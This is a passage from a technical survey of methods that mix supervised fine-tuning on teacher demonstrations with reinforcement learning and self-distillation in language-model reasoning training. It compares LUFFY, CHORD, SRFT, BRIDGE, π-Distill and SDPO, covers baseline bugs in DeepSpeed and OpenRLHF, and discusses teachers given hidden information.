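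which is zero when the teacher always does the same thing in states that look alike. The teachers that produced better students had lower estimates of this error. When the environment had no motor noise, the advantage disappeared, probably because the student could already work out the state almost exactly.

Song and colleagues describe this as a lightweight alternative to methods such as A2D. The developer only has to increase the noise while training the teacher, then train the student to imitate it as usual. Song and colleagues did not study tasks that require information-gathering actions, and noise is unlikely to solve them. In Tiger Door, a teacher trained with noisy movements may keep further from the trap, but it still receives the goal's location, so pressing the button does not help it.

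## Demonstrations and verifiable rewards in language-model training

Developers usually teach a language model to reason in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. The second is reinforcement learning (RL) on a *verifiable reward*, in which the model attempts problems itself and a program gives it 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. SFT thus gives RL a warm start. Since 2025, several groups have mixed the SFT and RL losses throughout training and reported better results, but bugs in widely used software had weakened their two-stage baselines.

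### The same mixture, a different obstacle

A language model writes an answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the history h consists of the question and the tokens so far. Given a demonstrated solution, or *trace*, with tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimises

L_SFT = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ|hₜ).

This is behavioural cloning, so adding a reinforcement learning loss gives the familiar weighted mixture. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, reach it from the other direction. They start from a single objective,

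J(π) − α·KL( μ ‖ π ),

where J is the expected reward and μ is the teacher's distribution over solutions. Its gradient is a policy gradient plus α times the SFT gradient. They conclude that the two losses can work together without intrinsic conflict. That goes too far, because the two terms of one objective can still pull in different directions. The fixed mixture in Poisoned Doors was a single objective too, and every weight above zero reduced the student's reward.

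The teacher here differs from the one in Poisoned Doors. Most of the traces in these experiments come from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that read the same question as the student. The student also sees every token so far, so *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can treat the problem as an MDP. There is usually no hidden fact for the student to average over. The main obstacle is that the student is too weak to find correct solutions by itself.

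Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic. The student attempts each question several times, usually eight, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R).

If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. A student that solves a question once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight 99% of the time. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, whose training reward collapsed to zero on a set of hard problems.

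Demonstrations can help with these problems. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. They sorted 1,000 test questions by how often the original model had solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the original model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some questions it could previously answer.

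### Imitating where the student fails

Ma and colleagues' method, ReLIFT, therefore uses imitation only on the hardest questions. The student trains by reinforcement learning, and whenever all its attempts at a question fail, the program adds the question and a correct trace to a buffer. Once the buffer holds enough for a batch, the student takes one SFT step on it. The SFT loss includes an entropy bonus to preserve some variety in the student's answers. ReLIFT used 8,640 of the 46,000 available traces.

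Hybrid post-training (HPT), from Lv and colleagues, makes the choice question by question. If P is the share of the student's attempts that succeed, the weight on imitation is

w = 1 if P ≤ γ, and w = 0 otherwise.

For the Qwen models they set γ to 0, so the student imitates only when all its attempts at a question fail. GRPO provides no learning signal in that case, so the two losses never apply to the same question, though they can still interfere through shared parameters. For Llama they set γ to 2/8, which gives up the reward signal on questions that the student sometimes solves.

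Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, try to limit the interference. They found that SFT changes parameters much more than reinforcement learning does, and that many of SFT's changes are unnecessary. When they discarded a random half of every gradient, the final score fell by 0.7 points under SFT and 4.2 under reinforcement learning. Like ReLIFT, their method alternates between the two, but during SFT it freezes the parameters that reinforcement learning has changed most.

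LUFFY, from Yan and colleagues, has no separate SFT loss. It places one teacher trace in a group with seven of the student's own attempts and applies GRPO to all eight. In their experiments, the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean. If k of the seven attempts succeed, the trace therefore has an advantage of

1 − (k+1)/8 = (7−k)/8.

This is 0.875 when the student always fails and zero when it always succeeds. The teacher's influence on each question fades as the student learns to solve it, with no schedule or threshold.

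The trace comes from a different policy, so the standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, partly because the two models may divide text into different tokens. The multiplier is then the student's probability p, so the student learns little from tokens to which it assigns low probability. In their tests, this version improved quickly, but it stopped exploring and ended up performing about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. LUFFY replaces p with p/(p + 0.1), which gives unlikely tokens more influence.

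### Weights that change during training

CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, uses the ordinary sum,

L = w·L_SFT + (1−w)·L_GRPO,

and lowers w during training. The authors point out that alternating methods such as ReLIFT amount to switching w back and forth between 1 and 0.

CHORD lowers w gradually, rather than switching suddenly as a warm start does, because when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had its own style of answering, was fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on a mathematics test first fell, then rose above its starting level and finally fell a little. Lowering w gradually worked better than the two-stage method, but the student still fully adopted the teacher's long-winded style. CHORD therefore also multiplies the SFT loss for each token by p(1−p), which is largest when the student gives that token a probability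 p of 0.5.

The table compares how strongly each method pushes up the log-probability of a teacher's token. It leaves out LUFFY's advantage and CHORD's overall weight w.

| Student's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY without reshaping | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

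Both methods give less weight to tokens that the student already predicts well, but they treat very unlikely tokens differently. Yan and colleagues think these tokens may contain reasoning skills the student lacks, while Zhang and colleagues worry that learning from them could disrupt the skills it already has. Both could be right about their own students, since LUFFY's main tests started with a base model and CHORD's with models that already had established patterns of response.

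Fu and colleagues base the weight on the student's entropy H, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. Their method, SRFT, minimises

L = 0.5·e^(−H)·L_SFT + L_trace + L_own,

where L_trace is a reinforcement learning loss on the teacher's traces, much like LUFFY's. L_own is the loss on the student's own attempts,

L_own = 0.1·e^H·E[ −log π(correct attempt) ] + E[ log π(wrong attempt) ].

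When H rises from 0 to 1, the weight on SFT falls from 0.5 to 0.18 and the weight on the student's correct attempts rises from 0.1 to 0.27. The idea is that imitating an unfamiliar style does more damage when the student is uncertain. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the average score from 59.1 to 55.1, and fixing the weight on correct attempts at 1 lowered it to 56.2. But the SFT weight never exceeds 0.5 in SRFT, so fixing it at 1 made it larger as well as constant. A constant SFT weight of 0.3 might have done as well as the adaptive one.

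AMFT, from He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, learns w from the reward. After a short SFT warm-up, it repeatedly updates

w ← clip( w + η₁·∂U/∂w + η₂·(H* − H) ),

where U is the expected reward on a separate set of validation questions, H* is a target entropy, η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and "clip" keeps w within set limits. Computing ∂U/∂w exactly would mean tracing the effect of w through the whole of training, so the program looks back over a single update. The derivative is then positive when a small SFT step would raise U more than a small reinforcement learning step would. This addresses the weakness of ADVISOR, whose weight depended on how predictable the teacher was and not on whether copying it paid.

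A one-step test can miss delayed gains, though. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, SFT lowered the score before raising it, so a rule of this kind would have reduced the weight on imitation during the dip. AMFT's warm-up may carry the student past that point. AMFT's entropy term is also described inconsistently, since the text describes raising w when the student is too uncertain, but the formula lowers it, as SRFT does.

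### When adding the losses lowers the reward

*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that some supervised updates help the student earn reward and others hinder it. To first order, a small SFT step changes the expected reward in proportion to −∇J·∇L_SFT. This is positive when copying the trace and earning reward require similar parameter changes, and negative when they require opposite ones. A single weight scales the helpful and harmful updates together.

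They tested the plain sum on three models. The scores are average percentages on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT and RL losses added | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The plain sum always scored between SFT and reinforcement learning, so the student would have done better without the demonstrations. Yan and colleagues found the same on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where adding an SFT loss to reinforcement learning lowered the average score from 45.5 to 40.1. Their combined run also took 73% more computing time than LUFFY, largely because the student had learned to write very long answers. But in a preliminary test by Fu and colleagues, the plain sum beat reinforcement learning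 alone and learned more efficiently than the two-stage method. The plain sum can therefore work, but it is an unreliable default.

BRIDGE is Chen and colleagues' alternative. It gives the student a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and repeats three updates.

1. The student takes a step on the weighted sum of the two losses.
2. A copy of the student, with the same adapter, takes a step on the reward alone.
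3. The adapter changes so as to fit the traces while increasing the student's lead in reward over the copy.

The comparison resembles the one in TGRL, which also trains a second policy without the teacher. TGRL uses the result to set the weight, whereas BRIDGE keeps the weight fixed and uses the result to adjust the adapter, which affects what the student learns from each trace. Without the third update, the score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as the score with the plain sum.

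BRIDGE was also robust to incorrect rewards. When Chen and colleagues reversed 20% of the rewards at random, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 32.2 to 13.9 with reinforcement learning, but only from 36.0 to 32.9 with BRIDGE. The traces were still correct, so the student could learn from them.

The size of BRIDGE's lead is less certain than its consistency, because two of the five tests are short competition exams and the student model answered each question only once. On Qwen2.5-3B, BRIDGE beat CHORD by an average of 3.5 points, but about five competition questions account for more than three quarters of that lead.

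### Two bugs in the baseline

The case for mixing imitation and reinforcement learning losses rests largely on comparisons with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues reported scores of 50.1 for LUFFY and 48.2 for the two-stage method, and Lv and colleagues reported 52.7 for HPT and 46.5 for the two-stage method. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the SFT stage in such comparisons was often faulty.

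The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of examples is often too big for a graphics card's memory, so the program splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. To save more of the card's memory, developers can keep the optimizer, which makes the update, in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, the code for this option copied over only the gradient from the first piece. With eight pieces to a batch, the model would have learned from an eighth of its data, with no error message. The bug affected several popular training programs built on DeepSpeed, including OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for SFT.

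The second bug was that OpenRLHF and some other programs averaged the loss within each small group of examples and then averaged the results. If one group has 1,000 solution tokens and another has 3,000, each token in the first counts three times as much as one in the second, although all tokens should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each condition. The scores are averages over six tests.

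| SFT program | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 |

The repaired program's results agree with verl's, which is good evidence that the repairs are right. The mixed methods had run in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug weakened only the baseline they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate one tenth of the one Yan and colleagues used. Limozin and colleagues scored 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with those of Yan and colleagues.

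They then compared the corrected two-stage method with five mixed methods, including Prefix-RFT, in which the student continues from the first part of a teacher's trace. "Other subjects" means tests of science and general knowledge, which the training did not cover.

| Method | Origin of the Qwen scores | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
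|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Three new runs | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | Three new runs | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | Three new runs | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | One new run | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| LUFFY | Published | 50.1 | 57.8 | – |
| ReLIFT | One new run | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | Published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
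| SRFT | Published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

In mathematics, the two-stage method leads the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. SFT alone beats every mixed method on Llama. The two-stage version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning beat every mixed method on Qwen using about half as much computing power as LUFFY, so extra computing power does not explain the two-stage method's lead.

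#### How far the correction reaches

The 3.8-point lead on Qwen is less certain than the lead on Llama. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Scores for the same method can vary a lot between groups. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published figure, a gap as large as the lead. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because its code was not public, and it scored 44.2 in mathematics, compared with the published 53.2. Still, these reruns scored below the published figures, so using published scores has probably not exaggerated the two-stage method's lead. On Llama, three of the five scores come from papers that used a different prompt, but that can hardly explain a 22-point difference.

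SRFT still leads the corrected two-stage method in other subjects, 62.5 to 59.9, but that lead also depends on the published figures. In Lv and colleagues' version, SRFT scored 80.5 and 36.8 on two of the three tests, below the two-stage method's 84.0 and 40.6. Their version may not match the original, so it will be unclear which method is better in these subjects until someone runs both under the same conditions.

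Limozin and colleagues also point out that the mixed methods they tested are meant to replace the SFT stage. A mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. They did not test this, and they trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

Chen and colleagues trained everything in verl and so avoided the DeepSpeed bug, which makes their results a partial check on the correction. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the two-stage method scored 45.5, ahead of LUFFY at 44.0 and SRFT at 39.8 and about level with CHORD at 45.9, which supports the correction. But BRIDGE scored 49.9, and on the small Llama model the two-stage method did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Early versions of verl did have the averaging bug, but the training settings may matter more. If the SFT stage used the learning rate Chen and colleagues give for their models, 5 ×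 10⁻⁷, its rate was a hundredth of the one in Limozin and colleagues' SFT, and reinforcement learning may again have started from a weak model.

### Why a warm start can work here

The warm start failed in Poisoned Doors because the demonstrations led the student away from door 1 and contained none of the code. A mathematical trace, by contrast, leads to the reward through steps that the student can see and take. It is as if the demonstrations in Poisoned Doors had shown the code. Copying the traces makes correct answers more common, and this gives GRPO more to work with. If the student solves a question with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

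1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸.

This is 0.8% when p is 0.001 and 98% when p is 0.6. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, Llama's success rate was about 60% after SFT, when reinforcement learning began. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, which started without an SFT stage, it began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues argue that under these methods the student has to learn the subject and refine its answers at the same time, while its own attempts still receive almost no reward.

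Switching to reinforcement learning also removes the bias that comes from keeping a fixed weight on the imitation loss. Once the student can solve the problems, it no longer has to match DeepSeek-R1's wording, and its answers get shorter. For Qwen, the average length fell from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while the reward kept rising.

However, a shared view of the question does not guarantee that a warm start will help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SFT lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 20.7 to 18.3, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 18.9. This model had already been through instruction training, like the one whose score dipped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On Qwen2.5-3B, SFT nearly doubled the mathematics score but cut the average on tests of code and science from 32.6 to 21.2. Reinforcement learning then raised that average only to 24.8, compared with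 35.4 for a student given reinforcement learning without SFT.

SFT can also make the student assign so much probability to the demonstrated tokens that it stops sampling others. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) describes newer methods that adjust the SFT loss to prepare the student for reinforcement learning. Some raise the probability of the correct token while preserving the relative probabilities of the alternatives, so that the student can still explore them during reinforcement learning.

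## Language-model teachers that are given hidden information

In the previous section, the teacher and the student received the same question. Researchers also add text to the teacher's prompt, such as the correct answer, a record of a successful attempt or the error messages from a failed one, and train the student to imitate the teacher without that text. When the teacher is the student with a longer prompt, this is called *self-distillation*. It needs no stronger model, and it gives the student a training signal at every token, whereas a verifiable reward gives one number per attempt.

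Giving the teacher hidden information can also recreate the imitation gap. Suppose a shopper asks a customer-service model to cancel their last order without giving the order number, which the model can look up. The teacher's prompt contains the number, so the teacher looks it up only 1% of the time and otherwise cancels the right order immediately. By policy averaging, the ideal imitator, which does not see the number, also looks it up 1% of the time. Otherwise it makes up a number, and if there are 1,000 equally likely orders, 99.9% of these made-up numbers are wrong.

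Mathematics is a little different, because the answer follows from the question. A student with enough capacity could memorise the answer to every training question, so in theory there is no imitation gap on those questions. But a student that has learned to state answers without working them out will fail on new questions, so a fair test must include them.

### Telling the teacher not to reveal what it knows

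*Better than Your Teacher* introduced LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), a form of DAgger. A teacher that sees the hidden state corrects the reasons and actions in the student's failed attempts. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher was GPT-4o, whose prompt listed where the objects were and told it to use this information without revealing it.

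The paper's bound shows why this restriction might help. After N rounds, the best student's return per step is at least

J(μ)/T − H·( ε + γ(N) ),

where J(μ) is the teacher's return, H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, ε is the average difference between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best student, and γ(N) is a training error. Extra information can raise both J(μ) and ε.

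To test this trade-off, the researchers wrote five prompts, each encouraging the teacher to use more of the hidden state than the one before. They started from a student that succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar games and trained it for one round with each teacher. The teacher that ignored the hidden state raised success to 73.1%, and the teacher with the middle prompt raised it to 91%. The teacher that used the hidden state freely lowered it to 5.2%.

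In one game, the player had to find two kettles. The middle teacher sent the student to stove burner 4, explaining that kettles are often on stove burners or countertops. The unrestricted teacher sent it to the same burner, but explained that the burner "contains the kettle". The middle teacher's action still depended on the hidden location, and only its explanation was general. Over many games, a student can learn from such actions where the game usually puts kettles, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves. A student that copies the unrestricted teacher's explanation learns to state locations it has not seen, and then acts on them.

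After further rounds, the student reached 91.8%, while GPT-4o without the hidden state reached 65.7%. A student taught by a copy of itself that saw the hidden state also reached 91.8%. LEAP's loss has no reward term, but the success signal determines which attempts the teacher corrects and which version of the student the researchers keep.

### Training teacher and student together

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) adds the reward back to the objective. Its method, π-Distill, is meant for learning from commercial models whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. It puts a record of such a model's successful actions in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher has to generate the reasoning itself.

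The teacher and student are one network with and without the hidden text. Let μ be the network's policy with it and π its policy without it. The teacher attempts each task several times and receives the task reward R. The network then trains on two objectives:

J_T = E_μ[ R ] − α·KL( μ ‖ π )

J_S = E_μ[ (π/μ)·R ] − α·KL( μ ‖ π ).

J_T changes only the teacher and J_S only the student, apart from the effects of sharing parameters. The training maximises v·J_T + (1−v)·J_S, where v is between 0 and 1. (Penaloza and colleagues write α for v and β for α.)

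Both objectives include the reward. In J_S, multiplying by π/μ turns an average over the teacher's attempts into the student's expected return. J_S is therefore the familiar mixture of reward and teacher-weighted divergence. This lets the student learn from successes it would rarely have had alone and, unlike in SFT, from the teacher's failures. In J_T, the divergence keeps the teacher close to behaviour the student can copy, as in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*.

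Their other method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), lets the student make the attempts and maximises

E_π[ R ] − α·KL( π ‖ μ ).

This is an imitation penalty that uses the student-weighted divergence, which language-model researchers call the *reverse KL*.

The direction of the divergence matters in the order-number example. Without a reward, the student looks up the number 1% of the time under the teacher-weighted divergence. Under the student-weighted one, how often it does so depends on how likely the teacher is to write each wrong number. If that chance is one in a million, the student looks up the number 91% of the time, because nearly every guess would be something the teacher almost never writes. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the figure falls to 50%. Adding the reward makes the student much less dependent on such details. With α at 0.25 and a reward of 1 for cancelling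 the right order, the student looks up the number 75% of the time instead of 1% under the teacher-weighted divergence, and 98% instead of 50% under the student-weighted one.

#### Results against SFT followed by reinforcement learning

The tests used TravelPlanner, in which the model uses tools to plan trips, and τ-Bench, in which it serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. For τ-Bench, the researchers trained the model only on the shop tasks. The hidden text came from successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and took one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a hint that the student model wrote after reading the attempt. The table gives success rates on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

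| Method | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B | Shop, Qwen3-8B | Airline, Qwen3-8B | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-4B | Shop, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% | 25.1% | 15.2% |
| SFT on actions, then RL | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 23.3% | 17.6% |
| SFT on actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| OPSD with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| π-Distill, v = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 25.3% |
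| π-Distill, v = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| π-Distill, v = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% | 28.2% | 22.5% |

SFT on actions alone is the fairest comparison because it has the same information as π-Distill. Every version of π-Distill beat it on both models. With Qwen3-8B, π-Distill also beat the two-stage method that had DeepSeek's reasoning, by up to 11.8 points on TravelPlanner. Its best lead in the shop was only two points, about the spread between the baseline's runs. The results for the new methods also use the best of the three forms of hidden text, so small leads may be luck. Faulty SFT has weakened such baselines before, so an independent repeat would be useful.

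The results may be good partly because the hidden text came from DeepSeek, which had to look things up with the same tools as the student. Its record therefore includes the lookups the student needs. In the shop, π-Distill with v = 0 did best when the teacher saw only the tool names, which show what to look up but not what the lookups returned. The researchers themselves attribute this to the tool names changing the teacher's behaviour least.

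For OPSD, the form of hidden information that revealed the most was usually best, except with Qwen3-8B in the shop. There, full tool calls moved the teacher furthest from the student and gave the worst result. The student's best score on the training tasks was lower than under reinforcement learning with no teacher. Including a reward in the objective therefore does not guarantee that hidden information will help.

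Penaloza and colleagues also searched for words such as "hint" and "secret" to check whether the student talks about text it cannot see. These words became more common in attempts during training, but not in the student's attempts on new tasks. A word search would miss a student that writes an order number it has never seen.

### Leaving the reward out

Three other papers from 2026 study self-distillation. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues propose self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao and colleagues show the teacher a reference solution. They also call their method OPSD, although it has no reward term. Shenfeld, who earlier developed TGRL, proposes another version with other colleagues in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual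 Learning*.

According to *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation*, a companion article to the π-Distill paper, all three methods use the plain divergence between student and teacher, and only Shenfeld's also partly uses the reward. SDPO still uses the reward to help choose which attempts to give the teacher. Zhao's method needs only the solutions.

Dropping the reward would be safe if the teacher already favoured whatever earns it. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, attribute this assumption to Shenfeld's paper. The ideal teacher would be

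π*(y) ∝ π(y)·exp( R(y)/α ),

which makes every correct answer y more likely by the same factor. They prove that, for a single question with a right-or-wrong reward, copying this teacher changes the student in the same direction as a policy gradient. But a real teacher that has read a solution may also change its style or skip steps, and the student will copy that too.

These methods also usually apply the loss to each token separately rather than as an imitation penalty, so the student gets no credit for making later agreement with the teacher easier by looking up the order number.

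#### Tests on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO beat GRPO on programming problems, but they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into separate training and test sets. After 200 steps, GRPO raised scores on new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points across three models, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO made large gains on the training problems, even on test cases it had not seen. These results are consistent with the student learning particular solutions instead of how to find them.

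They found the same pattern in science. Training with SDPO on one of four sciences lowered the average score in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

In tests of Zhao's method, the researchers varied what the teacher saw. Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out long reasoning first, called thinking mode. The student answered directly, and the teacher used either mode. The scores below are Qwen3-8B's averages on three mathematics competitions. The untrained student averaged 19.3.

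| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The student improved by copying the teacher's thinking. Giving the teacher a solution did not help, and a teacher without one was 11.5 points better. An irrelevant solution did as much harm as the correct one, so the harm probably came from how any solution changes the teacher's writing rather than from the information in the solution.

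*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that more detailed hidden text did not consistently produce better students. One of the models studied, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse with every kind of hidden text tested.

#### Students that stop checking

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how seeing a solution changes the teacher's writing. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that were hard for it. Without a solution in its prompt, the model solved 30%, and its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". With a full solution in its prompt, it solved 98%, and its answers averaged about 1,900 tokens and nine such words.

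They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Its score on the AIME24 competition fell from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2 after training on the others. All the training answers were correct, but the teacher that saw the solution had no need to check its work, just as the teachers in the earlier examples had no need to turn on the lights or listen for the tiger.

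The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so this experiment alone does not show that the missing expressions of doubt caused the harm. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model with GRPO while penalising words of doubt. Its performance also fell, even though training still included the true reward, but it fell less than under SDPO. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuning on correct answers without expressions of doubt lowered AIME24 scores from 13.3 to 6.7 for one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 for another. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so these drops equal two and four questions.

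The harm depends on how varied the training problems are. When trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On new competition problems, SDPO did worse than the model had before this training, regardless of the number of training problems.

None of these experiments tests SDPO with the task reward added to its loss and nothing else changed, so they do not show how much of the harm the reward would prevent. The results from π-Distill suggest that adding the reward helps, but they come from different tasks.

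### Separating ability from information

A teacher that is given hidden information can outperform the student because it is more capable or because it has seen that information, and the student can acquire only the first advantage. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) call confusing the two *privilege illusion*. In their tests, giving hints only to the teacher helped slightly at first, but performance later declined and the student's answers became less varied.

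Their method, dual on-policy distillation, estimates the difference in ability by giving the same hidden text z to the teacher and to a copy of the student. For each token y that the student writes, it computes

A = | log μ(y|h,z) − log π(y|h,z) |.

Because both models have read the same text, a large A should reflect a difference in ability. If A is small, the teacher's apparent lead probably comes from the text. The student imitates the teacher at full strength where A is above average and the teacher gives the token the higher probability. Elsewhere, it imitates either the teacher or its own informed copy, with a weight of 0.6 or 0.3. The loss does not include a task reward.

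To test the measure, Yu and colleagues left 20% of the tokens out of ordinary distillation. Leaving out the tokens with the largest A halved the improvement after 100 steps, and cut it by about four fifths in a model that also takes images as input. Leaving out random tokens or those with the smallest A made almost no difference. The tokens with a large A therefore matter most. Removing the others did not improve the student, so the test does not show that they carry harmful hidden information.

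Another test varied the hidden text. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the table shows the student's scores on two general benchmarks.

| Hidden text | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with their working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Short summary of hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
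| Steps without their working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

Showing the teacher the final answer worked worse than showing it no hidden information, and on C-Eval the student scored lower than before training. Showing the teacher an outline of the steps worked far better, probably because a student can learn to plan such steps itself. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints, so part of the gain may come from a much stronger model's knowledge.

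Measuring A does not solve the order-number problem. If the student looks up the number, the informed teacher and the informed copy of the student both assign that action a low probability, so A is small. The method then applies its weakest imitation, but this still moves the student towards its informed copy, which would skip the lookup. The loss has no reward term to counteract this.

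## When no reward can be specified

People can demonstrate considerate driving or helpful answers much more easily than they can write a formula to score them. Without such a formula, a developer can drop the reward term from the combined loss, supply only the part of the reward that demonstrations leave out, or learn a substitute reward from data.

### The losses without a reward

With the reward term removed, ADVISOR minimises the imitation loss alone, and each state s counts in proportion to its weight w(s). The proof of policy averaging still works, so the best student is

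π(a|h) = E[ w(S) μ(a|S) | f(S) = h ] / E[ w(S) | f(S) = h ],

a reweighted average of the teacher's actions. An action that the teacher never takes still has a probability of zero. In Poisoned Doors the student never enters the code, and it earns −2/3 like any other imitator.

The weights can even make the student worse than ordinary imitation would. Suppose the teacher always chooses the same action in a given state, and the auxiliary actor has learned the ordinary average m(a|h). The weight is then m(a|h)^β, and the reweighted average is proportional to m(a|h)^(1+β), which exaggerates the teacher's most common choice. For example, suppose action A earns 1 in 40% of episodes and nothing in the rest, while action B earns 0.01 in the other 60%, and only the teacher knows which kind of episode it is in. An ordinary imitator chooses A 40% of the time and earns 0.16 on average. With β = 4, ADVISOR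 without a reward chooses A only 12% of the time and earns 0.05, although always choosing A would earn 0.4.

In TGRL, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the multiplier λ changes only when the student's return differs from that of a second policy trained on the reward alone. Without a reward, both returns are zero, so λ stays at its starting value. Changing λ would make no difference anyway, because it would only rescale the imitation term, which is the only term left. The second policy has nothing to learn, but it still collects half of the episodes.

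COSIL still adjusts its coefficient to keep the average disagreement at the target D̄. The target lets the student depart somewhat from the teacher to gain reward, but when there is no reward, nothing guides those departures.

#### An incentive to look

TGRL and COSIL use an imitation penalty, which can lead an agent to gather some information even without a reward, as in the dark grid with the light switch.

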